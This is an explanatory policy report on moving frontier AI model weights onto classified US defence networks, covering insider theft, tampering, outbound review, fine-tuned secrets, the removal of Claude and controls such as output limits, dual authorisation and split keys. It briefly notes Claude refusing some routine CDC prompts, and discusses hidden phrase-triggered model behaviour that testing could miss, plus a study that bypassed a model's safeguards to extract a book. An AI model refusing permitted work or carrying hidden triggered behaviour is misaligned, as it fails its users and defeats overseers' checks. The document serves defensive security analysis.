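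The target limits the delay after a release but does not set a number of deliveries. If three developers each released six models a year and four sites took all of them, there would be 72 crossings.

No public figures appear to show whether the department is meeting the target. The replacement of Claude began in March and was still unfinished in September, which suggests that changes on classified networks can take much longer, though Vincent reported that the part involving Palantir had finished months earlier. This is only a rough guide, because changing suppliers is harder than installing a supplier's next version.

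A replacement model has to pass security reviews, which probably take longer than installing the files. A source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A host that wants to meet a 30-day target therefore has to shorten the reviews or start them earlier. Starting earlier means receiving the weights before the public release, when a stolen copy would be worth most to a competitor or a rival state.

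Hegseth's memo adds pressure to shorten the checks on the delivery path, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and it lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among the possible obstacles. Many of the controls on the delivery path come from orders and policies rather than statute, so the board could in principle waive some of them, although the memo does not mention removable media or insiders.

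### Theft: the copies left behind

If a drive goes missing in transit, somebody will notice within hours, because the courier has signed for it and the host is expecting it. Once the model is running, nobody needs the drive or the staging copy any more, so stealing or copying either one may disrupt no one's work and go unnoticed.

If each of the 48 crossings leaves one drive and one staging copy, the host and the developer have 96 copies to account for each year. How many exist at any moment depends on how long staff keep them:

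average number of leftover copies = copies created per year × fraction of a year each is kept

If staff erased every copy after a week, they would have about two copies at a time. If they waited 90 days, they would have about 24, and eight of those would hold the newest model.

At one day per journey, 48 deliveries put drives in transit for a total of 48 days a year. With 90-day retention, the leftovers add up to 8,640 days on which somebody could take a copy, 180 times as many. These retention periods are assumptions, but NSA's media policy sets no deadline for wiping a drive that stays in the building, so 90 days is hardly pessimistic.

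Keeping track of 96 copies is also hard. If staff handle each copy correctly 99 per cent of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 96, or about 38 per cent. Files are harder to count than people, and in 2013 NSA couldn't produce a reliable count of its data transfer agents.

The readable staging copy is a bigger worry than the encrypted delivery drive. It is most exposed if the staging machine is unclassified, because then neither the rules for classified media nor the SIPRNet ban on writing to removable media applies.

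Backups are in addition to the 96, and the person who erases the original may not know that a backup exists. SIPRNet's removable-media order exempts most backup tapes, so a complete record under that order could still omit a full copy of the model.

Better hardware might eventually reduce the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that experts ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights, which still has to be developed, eighth among the most important areas of AI security work.

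Old copies lose value as better models appear, but this helps less when updates are frequent, because each delivery leaves a copy of the current model alongside the outdated ones.

### Tampering: substituted files

A thief needs access to a complete copy of the model, but someone who wants to sabotage a deployment may need to change only one small file. The developer's signature protects the files it covers, so if a courier swaps the weights on a drive, the replacements should fail the signature check on arrival.

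Configuration is harder to protect, because the host may have good reasons to edit the model's standing instructions or its list of permitted users after delivery. The developer's signature can't cover those local edits. A host administrator who rewrote the instructions could change the answers every user receives, while the weights still matched the developer's hash. The host needs its own record of who approved each version of the configuration.

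An administrator could also reinstall an older model with a known flaw, since its signature is still valid.

### Tampering: malware that arrives with an update

The best-known case of malicious code entering American military networks on removable media is agent.btz, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another). It got in when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East in 2008. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, confirmed this two years later. A New York Times report reproduced by the Atlantic Council quotes him calling it "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever".

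The worm reached a network run by Central Command and spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems, according to Lynn's account in IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008*. The Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove it. Lynn said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, but that is contested (Brookings, *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack*). He also wrote that data "could be transferred" to servers under foreign control, which does not establish that any was.

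According to the security vendor Netsurion, agent.btz was a variant of an existing worm that copied itself from a drive to a computer and then to the next drive. NSA's current limits on reusing drives would interrupt that cycle, but they wouldn't undo the first infection, which took only one drive in 2008.

A model delivery carries a similar risk, mainly in the inference software, drivers and patches that come with the weights. A scanner may recognise a variant of a known worm, but it is much less likely to recognise code that an insider wrote for one particular host, because nobody has seen that code before.

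A release engineer could hide malicious code in the inference software before the developer signs it. A loyal courier and data transfer agent could then follow every rule and still deliver the code.

### Tampering: a model that behaves differently

The Pentagon has argued in court that an AI developer might deliberately alter a model through an update. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, first told the court that Anthropic might change Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates, which government lawyers later called "model poisoning". Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports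 that government lawyers had also argued at a March hearing that Anthropic could, in theory, update Claude in a way that endangered national security.

Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and wrote that the Pentagon had not documented any supply chain concerns about the company before the dispute. But Lin also wrote that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates without detection "if they wanted to".

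A separate case under a different statute had the opposite outcome. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, ruling that the defense secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

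Both cases are about whether the government may distrust a company. Insiders are a different problem, because a company's good conduct is weak evidence that nobody on its release team is disgruntled or bribed. The company would lose its customers if anyone discovered sabotage, but an employee might expect someone else to take the blame.

The host may not notice hidden biases in a model. Evaluators give each new Claude model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why this testing would miss hidden biases. Simple statistics explain at least part of why it could miss them.

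Suppose evaluators ask *n* independent questions and get no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 10,000 clean answers, the evaluators can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of answers to similar questions are bad. That is reassuring for most purposes, but a network handling 100,000 questions a day could still produce nearly 30 bad answers in that time.

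The formula only works for questions like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover a hidden behaviour that depends on a particular phrase. Trying every phrase is impractical. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 quadrillion four-word sequences, and testing a million a second would take more than 300 years.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor should still catch clumsy tampering that makes the model worse overall. Current security research gives a host little reason to be confident of catching subtler changes. Thiergart and colleagues consider even the best available defences against hostile incoming data insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, though their judgement applies to finished weights only by analogy.

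Few people on the delivery path can change a model's behaviour precisely, because they would have to train or edit readable weights and then get the result past the signature check. Staff at the developer can do this before the weights are signed. A host administrator could try it after the weights are loaded, but deployed weights are static, so a later hash of the installed files would expose the change if someone other than that administrator ran the check.

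### The case for frequent updates

A host could reduce all these exposures by accepting fewer updates, but fixes would then arrive later. Sonatype, which sells software for disconnected networks, points out that a fix can't reach such a network faster than the host's transfer schedule allows. If a flaw is found at a random moment, the host waits, on average, half the interval between updates for the fix. If the four sites moved from monthly to quarterly deliveries, they would have 16 crossings a year instead of 48, and 32 leftover copies instead of 96, but the average wait for a fix would rise from about 15 days to about 46.

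Until an update arrives, an attacker who knows about the flaw it fixes may not need an insider. A classifier that fails to block a forbidden use also keeps failing until it is replaced.

The tradeoff is easier if the host treats weights and other files separately. A security patch for the inference software contains no weights, so weekly patches create no new opportunity to steal the model, though they do create opportunities to tamper with the software. A host could therefore accept patches often and full models less often. The Pentagon's 30-day target makes it harder to accept models less often, because it is specifically about new models.

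Transfers across a guarded boundary are also easier to supervise than ordinary network traffic. Sonatype argues that each one is a deliberate event at a known point, and that connected organisations spend millions trying to get something similar. Forty-eight crossings a year is less than one a week, few enough for a person to review every one. But the reviewer can check only what the log records, and an entry showing that an authorised agent loaded an approved model on the right day would look the same whether or not the agent kept a copy.

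The most serious objection is that an insider may not need the delivery path. A host administrator can reach the installed weights at any time, and some of the developer's own staff can reach the original weights without accessing a classified network. A delivery gives these people little extra opportunity to steal the model.

A host administrator who wants to steal the installed model has to get a terabyte of data out of a network designed to prevent that. The delivery path adds most to the risk of theft on the low side, where copies, including those on delivery drives and unclassified staging machines, have left the developer's data centre but are not yet under the classified network's controls.

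Stricter security won't necessarily remove the drives. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and physically limit how fast data can leave. Transfers too large for that limit would require encrypted physical media.

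## What may come back out, and what happens when a deployment ends?

In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model. After learning of the refusals, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On a classified network, Anthropic can't see the prompts. Before it could start on a fix, someone with access would have to describe the problem in writing, and a reviewer would have to confirm that the description revealed no classified information.

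A bug report is one of several things that people might want to move from the high side to the low side.

| Item | Who might want it outside | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error logs | The developer, to fix faults | Yes, if they are plain text. A copy of the machine's memory after a crash is unreadable and may contain both prompts and weights |
| Usage records | The developer, for billing and planning | Yes, but totals can reveal activity |
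| Evaluation results | The developer, to improve the next model | Yes, though the test questions may be secret |
| Fine-tuned weights | The developer, or another agency | No |
| Failed drives | The manufacturer, for a warranty replacement | No |
| The original weights | The developer, if it wants no copy left behind | No, but a machine can compare the hash |

Even numerical data needs careful review before it leaves a classified network. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, has a monitoring feature that records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic can't read the scores. A reviewer could check a month of scores quickly, but a cluster of high scores on one date might suggest that something happened that day. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the same problem with declassified documents, which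 an adversary can combine to infer something that no single document reveals.

### How a reviewer clears a file

The most detailed public instructions are in *Trusted Download*, an old DSS procedure for contractors that covers releasing information from a classified system at a lower classification level than the system's. The reviewer has to be a "knowledgeable user" who knows the subject and the classification guides well and has been trained in how such transfers go wrong.

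For large printed products, the procedure requires the reviewer to check at least 20 per cent of the output. For electronic files, DSS told reviewers to read the entire file and not "random samples". However, the broader contractor rules allowed sampling of large volumes if the responsible security agency had approved the technique.

A reviewer following the Windows version would:

1. convert the file to plain text, HTML or one of three image formats, opening presentations and drawings in their original program first to check every layer;
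2. look for hidden text, tracked changes, comments, and anything sitting behind a picture;
3. copy the file to brand-new media and write-protect it;
4. compare the copy with the original and confirm that nothing else came along;
5. label the media and record what left, who was involved and the date.

DSS still didn't fully trust this. It considered the only "SAFE" method to be printing the material, reviewing the pages and scanning them into the other system, because the electronic file stays on the original system.

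Outsiders can't readily check whether the 20 per cent minimum is still in force, because DCSA (formerly DSS) doesn't publish its current guide. DCSA's template for data transfer agents keeps the same five file formats. On SIPRNet, each site has its own written procedures. A developer should therefore ask the host for its procedure and not assume the old figure applies.

The Pentagon wants software to take over some of this judgement. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system that uses AI to help manage classification, Lawrence reported. If the trial works, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials now make. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling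 but also spread mistakes faster. A tool like this might clear error logs and evaluation reports more quickly, but a file of weights would give it much less information to judge by.

### Why weights fail the review

Under DSS instructions for Unix systems, reviewers had to treat unintelligible data as classified at the level of the whole system. They also had to assume that binary databases, compressed archives and executable programs were classified, since nobody could judge them without "intensive technical analysis".

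Each of those had a workaround. A reviewer could export the database to text, unpack the archive, or release the program's source code so that someone outside could rebuild the program. None of these works for weights. Exporting a model as text produces a trillion decimal numbers that nobody can interpret. The closest thing to source code is the training data and the training program, but if the host trained the model on secret documents, it can't release the training data.

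Applying the 20 per cent rule to a printout shows how badly the method fits. The illustrative one-terabyte model would fill about 670 million pages:

670 million × 0.2 = 134 million pages

One reviewer reading a page a minute, day and night, would need about 255 years to finish, without finding out anything about what the model had learned.

DSS let contractors use other formats and procedures if the government customer accepted the extra risk in writing. An official could in principle release weights that way, but would be taking a chance, since no reviewer could have established what was in the file.

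### When a model has learned secrets

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of material, such as an agency's intelligence reports. It changes the weights, and some of the material may become recoverable from them.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) measured how much public text models memorise. They took passages from the training data, gave models the opening of each, and checked whether the models continued it word for word. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data by this test. Larger models memorised more, as did models that had seen a passage many times, and longer openings drew out more of the text.

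Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent models from reproducing their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim. With GPT-4.1 they recovered only about 4 per cent.

The internet contains many copies of a famous novel, so these results probably overstate how much a model would retain of a secret report it saw once or twice. But intelligence reports also repeat information, and a name or location can do harm even without the surrounding paragraph. If a reviewer tries to extract a secret and fails, the model may still contain it.

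There is also a legal reason to expect classification. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, covers "generating in new form" information that is already classified, and the new material takes the markings of its sources. Weights that can reproduce a Secret report fit that description fairly well. They might even need a higher marking than any of the source documents, because under DSS's procedure a combination of files can be more sensitive than each file alone.

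The best argument for releasing such a model would rest on differential privacy, a training method that adds calibrated noise. It guarantees that including or leaving out any one document changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With a small enough ε, the model can't reveal much about a single document. But the guarantee is weaker for a fact that appears in hundreds of documents, and agencies often record the things they care about most that way.

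The Pentagon does not appear to have published a rule on how to classify weights trained on secret documents. Until it does, a developer should assume that those weights can't leave the classified network.

A fine-tuned model contains the developer's most valuable property and possibly the government's secrets. When the contract ends, the developer can't take the model back and may not want the host to keep it. Only destroying it protects both the property and the secrets, but the host then loses whatever it spent on training.

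A host can limit the loss by keeping its changes separate from the original weights. Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves those weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate file called an adapter, often less than 1 per cent of the model's size. The adapter is probably classified, but the host may be able to train a similar one for the next model from the same data. Or the host can skip training and have ordinary software look up relevant documents and add them to each prompt.

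### Weights that have only been stored

Answering classified questions does not change a model's weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that a deployed model can't change on its own, although Emil Michael warned in a March 2026 memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. After a year of use, the classified information is in the prompt logs, saved conversations, temporary files and any documents that staff connected to the model.

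For unmodified weights, the host can compare the file's hash with the one in the developer's signed manifest, which is a better test than human review. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since it arrived, so no classified information has been added to it.

The test can clear the file but not the drive, which keeps the classification of the system it has been connected to. There is also little reason to use the test, because the developer still has its original and gains nothing from getting a copy back. A thief could exploit an approved procedure for moving a terabyte of weights out of a classified network, so erasing the file on site is safer.

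### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the most prominent public case of a frontier model being withdrawn from classified networks. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a phase-out of up to six months. In early March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a second, nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180-day period, moving the deadline from 2 September to 29 September.

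Officials had to begin with critical missions such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline, though the department could allow exemptions.

Michael's figure of about 90 per cent dates from 10 September. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, whose Maven system had run Claude, then said that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir carried out part of the switch, so Sankar had an interest in calling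 it smooth, but the BBC's report is consistent with his account.

So the transition appears to be complete or nearly complete, but all these statements are about which models are in use. Michael was counting work that had moved to other models, and a host can move all its work to ChatGPT while Claude's weights stay on a disk.

The difference matters much less on an ordinary network. When the civilian agencies cut off Claude, the Department of Homeland Security planned firewall blocks and the Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable its accounts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Those steps are enough when the model runs in somebody else's data centre, but they would leave a complete model on a classified network.

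No public account appears to explain whether staff erased Claude's weights from the classified networks, destroyed the drives or kept a copy, or who checked. The Pentagon declined to discuss details of the transition with Scientific American in March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department wanted another supplier, but it is unclear whether the department accepted.

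Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, so there may have been a lot to remove. A thorough search would have to cover old versions as well as the last one, and any copies left on test machines.

The withdrawal may also have been incomplete. The court cited news reports from April that NSA, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The order doesn't specify which network NSA used.

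A host can have legitimate reasons to keep one copy. Investigators looking into a past decision might need the exact model that contributed to it. Litigation could be another reason, and Anthropic was still fighting the ban in court in October. If the Pentagon kept a copy for either reason, that copy could be stolen for as long as it existed.

### Erasing a model and destroying the drives

Deleting a file usually removes only the record of where it is stored. The data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it. Overwriting the file works on a magnetic disk but is unreliable on a solid-state drive, which moves data to spread the wear and may keep old copies in areas that ordinary software can't reach.

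NIST's guidelines on media sanitisation, SP 800-88, divide the methods by how hard it would be to recover the data:

- **Clear** means overwriting data through the drive's normal commands, which defeats ordinary recovery software.
- **Purge** means using stronger methods, such as a drive's built-in erase function or a powerful magnet for magnetic disks, to defeat a well-equipped laboratory.
- **Destroy** means making the data unrecoverable and the drive unusable.

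Purging also includes cryptographic erasure, which suits large models. If the host has always kept the weights encrypted, it can erase the 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. This takes seconds and makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including those on forgotten backup tapes. It fails if somebody kept a copy of the key or a decrypted copy of the model.

Erasing the encryption key doesn't replace the destruction that NSA requires before a classified drive leaves its control. A magnet can't erase a solid-state drive, which stores data as electric charge, so NSA's manual calls for grinding such drives into particles about 2 millimetres across. A sensible host would erase the key on the day the deployment ends and grind the drives when it has a batch ready.

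### What a developer can learn from outside

A developer without access to the site has to rely on records. The destruction record that NSA's policy requires would be a good start, because it lists serial numbers that the developer can match against its delivery receipts. The developer should also ask for the serial numbers of drives the host supplied, since most of the copies on the classified network will be on those.

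The old review procedure works well for outbound destruction records because they are short and in plain text, so a reviewer can read every word. If the building's location is sensitive, the host can replace it with a code.

Other evidence can support the record. A tamper-resistant device that holds the decryption key can produce a signed statement that it has erased the key, and the developer can check that statement from anywhere. An inspector from another agency could watch the shredding and sign separately. A bag of shredded fragments would be very weak evidence because nobody could tell which drive they came from.

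All of this evidence covers only the copies that somebody listed. A signed statement that the key is gone does not rule out a decrypted copy on a test server, and a truthful certificate for 12 drives does not account for a thirteenth. The record is therefore only as reliable as the inventory, which the host has to start when the model arrives.

The compliance process for removing Claude was not designed to give Anthropic this kind of assurance. Contractors certified to the Pentagon that they had complied with a ban on the company's products, and the department collected compliance reports through an official website. Neither side appears to have said publicly that Anthropic received a list of destroyed drives.

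## Which further controls would reduce the insider risk, and what do they cost?

Most work on protecting frontier weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level could probably stop:

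- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attempts;
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees;
- SL4: most routine operations by leading state-backed groups;
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

Each level includes the controls of all the levels below it. The levels concern theft, so a system could reach a high level and still be open to tampering. RAND also considered on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model. This is the closest match to a classified network.

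The SL3 class of attackers includes insiders, but a hostile state can recruit one too. RAND's experts estimated a 60 to 80 per cent chance that an SL3 attacker could succeed through bribery against an arbitrary target, and a chance above 80 per cent for a top state. These figures are rough averages of opinion, but they suggest that vetting is not enough. The most useful extra controls are those that still work after an attacker has recruited one person.

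### A draft standard for AI laboratories

RAND offered its levels as benchmarks, not as a standard. Thiergart and colleagues have since begun writing a standard for SL5, and published version 0.1 in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The group's other planned outputs include a roadmap and working prototypes, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

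The draft is for AI laboratories, especially one that is close to automating its own research. It doesn't bind government networks, so applying it to them is an analogy. Its main requirements are:

- a protected network with no connection to outside networks;
- "weight enclaves" inside that network, which hold only the machines that need the weights and run only tested, signed code;
- a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave;
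- encrypted physical media for transfers too large for that limit;
- dual authorisation for operations on the weights;
- a separate staging area for incoming data.

A classified network already has some version of the first and last of these. The enclave is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it would separate the model's machines from the rest of the classified network. An administrator with an account elsewhere on the network could use the model but couldn't reach the weights file.

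### How slowly should data leave?

The case for an outbound limit is simple. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, a thief can't send out more than 10 gigabytes of anything, whatever the method of attack, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. The limit works even if nobody detects the theft. For the illustrative one-terabyte model and a limit of one megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

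In that time the host might notice the theft, and the developer might release a better model.

Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. RAND suggested two limits, both stricter than one megabit per second for a model of this size. At SL4, the data leaving over network connections in a year may total no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. At SL5, a completely isolated network may release no more than 50 gigabytes a month by all routes together, including drives and paper.

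A thief may not need the whole terabyte, since a copy of the model stored at lower precision can still work well. RAND therefore advises planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

| Limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |

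Nine days leaves little time to catch anyone. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that compression could cut the time needed to steal weights over a network from months to days. A host that wants three months' warning should therefore set its limit well below one megabit per second.

How low the limit can be set depends on how much output the model normally sends. Thiergart and colleagues say the approach requires the weights to be much larger than the output that legitimately crosses the boundary; otherwise, the organisation needs other controls. Suppose a site answers 100,000 questions a day, with an average answer of 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes. That is 300 megabytes a day, so the answers would take more than nine years to add up to one terabyte. The average rate is only 28 kilobits per second. A limit of 100 kilobits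 per second would leave room for busy hours and increase the time needed to send one terabyte from 93 days to about two and a half years.

Output limits suit text because it is small and compresses well. A model that produced images, video or large batches of software would be more likely to reach the same limit, and users would notice the delay. Thiergart and colleagues suggest doing more of the processing inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some thought them very effective and nearly painless, while others thought they would do little for security and severely harm legitimate use. For a site that mainly handles text, the arithmetic supports the first view.

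The one-megabit limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. Carrying a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, or 13,000 times the limit. But the limit does force an insider who has been working from another room to go to the machines in person. At SL4, RAND calls for staff to remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and for a ban on phones and drives near the machines. Data delivered on a drive would then need to go through a separate loading station whose connection only lets data flow into the enclave.

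Small secrets can also pass easily through a limit designed for weights. A 32-byte decryption key would cross a one-megabit-per-second link in less than a millisecond, and a short note about how the developer built the model would also get through quickly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone could pass on some of that knowledge in a brief conversation.

### The missing rules on drives

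Thiergart and colleagues require "appropriate physical safeguards" for the encrypted media that carry large transfers, but they don't specify those safeguards. Their draft adapts controls from ten families in NIST's catalogue, but media protection isn't one of them. The draft therefore has no rules on how staff label a drive of weights, where they store it or when they must destroy it.

The first version of the standard deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves out rules for drives because an organisation can write them in weeks. The complete standard is supposed to build on the Pentagon's IL6 requirements, and a later version will show how the two fit together.

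But adding the IL6 rules would not solve the earlier problem that a drive of commercial weights may be unclassified when it leaves the developer. The draft solves a similar problem with buildings by taking the government's construction rules for secure rooms and replacing "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information", which includes the most sensitive models. With the same substitution, the media rules would cover a drive as soon as the developer copied the weights onto it.

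RAND's rule for SL5 is much stricter. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and each storage device may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. For the illustrative model, that is 10 gigabytes, so a double-layer DVD would qualify but a Blu-ray disc would not. The rule works well for logs and test results, but it would make it impossible to deliver a whole model on ordinary drives.

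RAND makes an exception for a sealed hardware module that would hold the weights and run the model but could not output the weights. RAND expects on-premises deployments at SL5 to use these modules. A host could then run a model that none of its staff could copy. RAND knew of no working example in 2024, and the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues described in 2026 was still a proposal. Until a working module exists, hosts and developers will have to keep using ordinary encrypted drives and agree on their own rules for them.

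### Two approvals for every copy

Dual authorisation is the most direct control against a single corrupt insider. Thiergart and colleagues want machines to enforce it for operations on the weights, and want at least one of the two approvers to come from the most thoroughly vetted staff. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights from SL3 upwards. It would also allow no more than 20 people to make copies.

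Suppose that one in every 200 authorised people would misuse their access, and that 20 people can copy the weights. The chance that the group contains at least one such person is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

If one person in 200 would misuse their access, a group of 20 has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one such person and about a 0.45 per cent chance of containing at least two. Requiring two people to approve access therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 20, and the two would still have to find each other. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person decides to misuse access independently, which may not be true of friends or people with the same grievance against the same manager.

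The rule also fails if the second person approves without checking the request, or lends out a password, as some of Snowden's colleagues did. Physical security keys make credentials harder to share. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce collusion. Having a computer choose the second approver at random for each request could reduce it further.

Having a second person approve individual steps takes little staff time. Each of the 48 crossings in the earlier example might have five steps that need a second person: copying the weights to a drive, releasing the key, loading the model, changing a guard's rules and destroying the leftover copies. If each step takes half an hour, the second person spends 120 hours a year on them, or about three working weeks.

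Constant supervision costs far more. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network. If a site staffs such an area around the clock, with each employee working about 1,800 hours a year:

2 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,800 hours ≈ 10 full-time staff

Four sites would need about 40 people. A host with a limited budget would do better to keep the server room locked and empty most of the time, and require two people whenever someone enters.

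### Splitting the key

Encryption already prevents a courier from reading the weights, provided that nobody gives the courier the key. Splitting the key extends the same protection to the person who holds the key. In the simplest method, the developer generates a random string as long as the key and gives it to one custodian. The second custodian gets the result of comparing that string with the key, bit by bit, and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ:

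second share = key ⊕ first share

Repeating the comparison with the two shares recovers the key. One share alone is useless, because it is equally consistent with all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

If a key is split between two custodians and either is ill, nobody can start the model. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 avoids this by letting any two custodians from a larger group recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian gets one other point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point doesn't, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.) If each custodian is available 95 per cent of the time, requiring any two of three custodians instead of both of two raises the key's availability from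 about 90 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

Split keys are most useful with late decryption, in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach the machine that will run them. A delivery would go like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights but leaves the inference software readable, then signs both.
2. A courier or a guard brings everything to the staging area. Staff scan the software and check the signatures on all the files.
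3. A data transfer agent loads the files, with the weights still encrypted.
4. Two custodians who never handle the drive enter their shares on the machine that will run the model.
5. The machine combines the shares and decrypts the weights into memory. The stored copy stays encrypted.

No courier or transfer agent holds both the file and the key, and the staging area never contains a readable model. A forgotten drive is also much less dangerous, because it can't be read without the key.

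The cost is that the host can't inspect the weights until they are inside its network, and some hosts may refuse to accept that.

A developer that keeps a share the host needs at every restart can switch the model off by withholding it, which the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. The developer's share should therefore pass to a second government office once the model is installed. The developer then has to trust that two officials won't collude. This is weaker protection than keeping a share, but it is probably the most a military host would accept.

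RAND would go further at SL5 and allow no recovery of lost keys, so that nobody can get a key by pretending to have lost it. If too many key shares were lost on a classified network, its users would then have to wait for a new delivery. RAND accepts downtime for the sake of security, but a commander who depends on the model may not.

Once the model is running, the split key offers much less protection. The processors need the weights in unencrypted form, and an administrator who controls the server may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by having the hardware block access even by the machine's administrator. Gekker and colleagues report that experts ranked it fourth in importance among areas of AI security work, and RAND found overwhelming agreement about its value. But Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors don't claim commercial versions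 can withstand physical attacks, including those by an insider standing next to the server.

### Courier or permanent link?

Supporters of couriered media can argue that it gives attackers no network connection to exploit. Attackers can use a flaw in a guard at any time of year, whereas a drive is in transit for a day. A small team can watch each delivery from start to finish, and a mistake usually affects only one drive. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives this view some support. It forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves and leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand a capable state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

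The case for a permanent guarded link is that people are the weak point and a link needs fewer of them. Nobody carries the file, and no used drive has to be kept in a safe afterwards. The guard applies the same checks to every transfer and logs each one automatically, whereas a tired transfer agent might skip a step. If the link runs through a data diode, it gives data no new way out of the classified network. Many hosts will also want a link for software patches, so they will have a standing connection whether or not the weights use it.

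| | Couriered media | Permanent guarded link |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, full model | About a day, depending on distance | 15 minutes to 40 hours at published speeds |
| Speed, small patch | About a day | Seconds or minutes |
| Staffing | Several people for each delivery | Few people for each delivery, but administrators and reaccreditation all year |
| Collusion needed to steal the model, with a split key | Someone with the drive and two custodians | A guard administrator and two custodians |
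| Typical failure | One lost, late or forgotten drive | A bad rule or software flaw that affects every transfer until someone notices |

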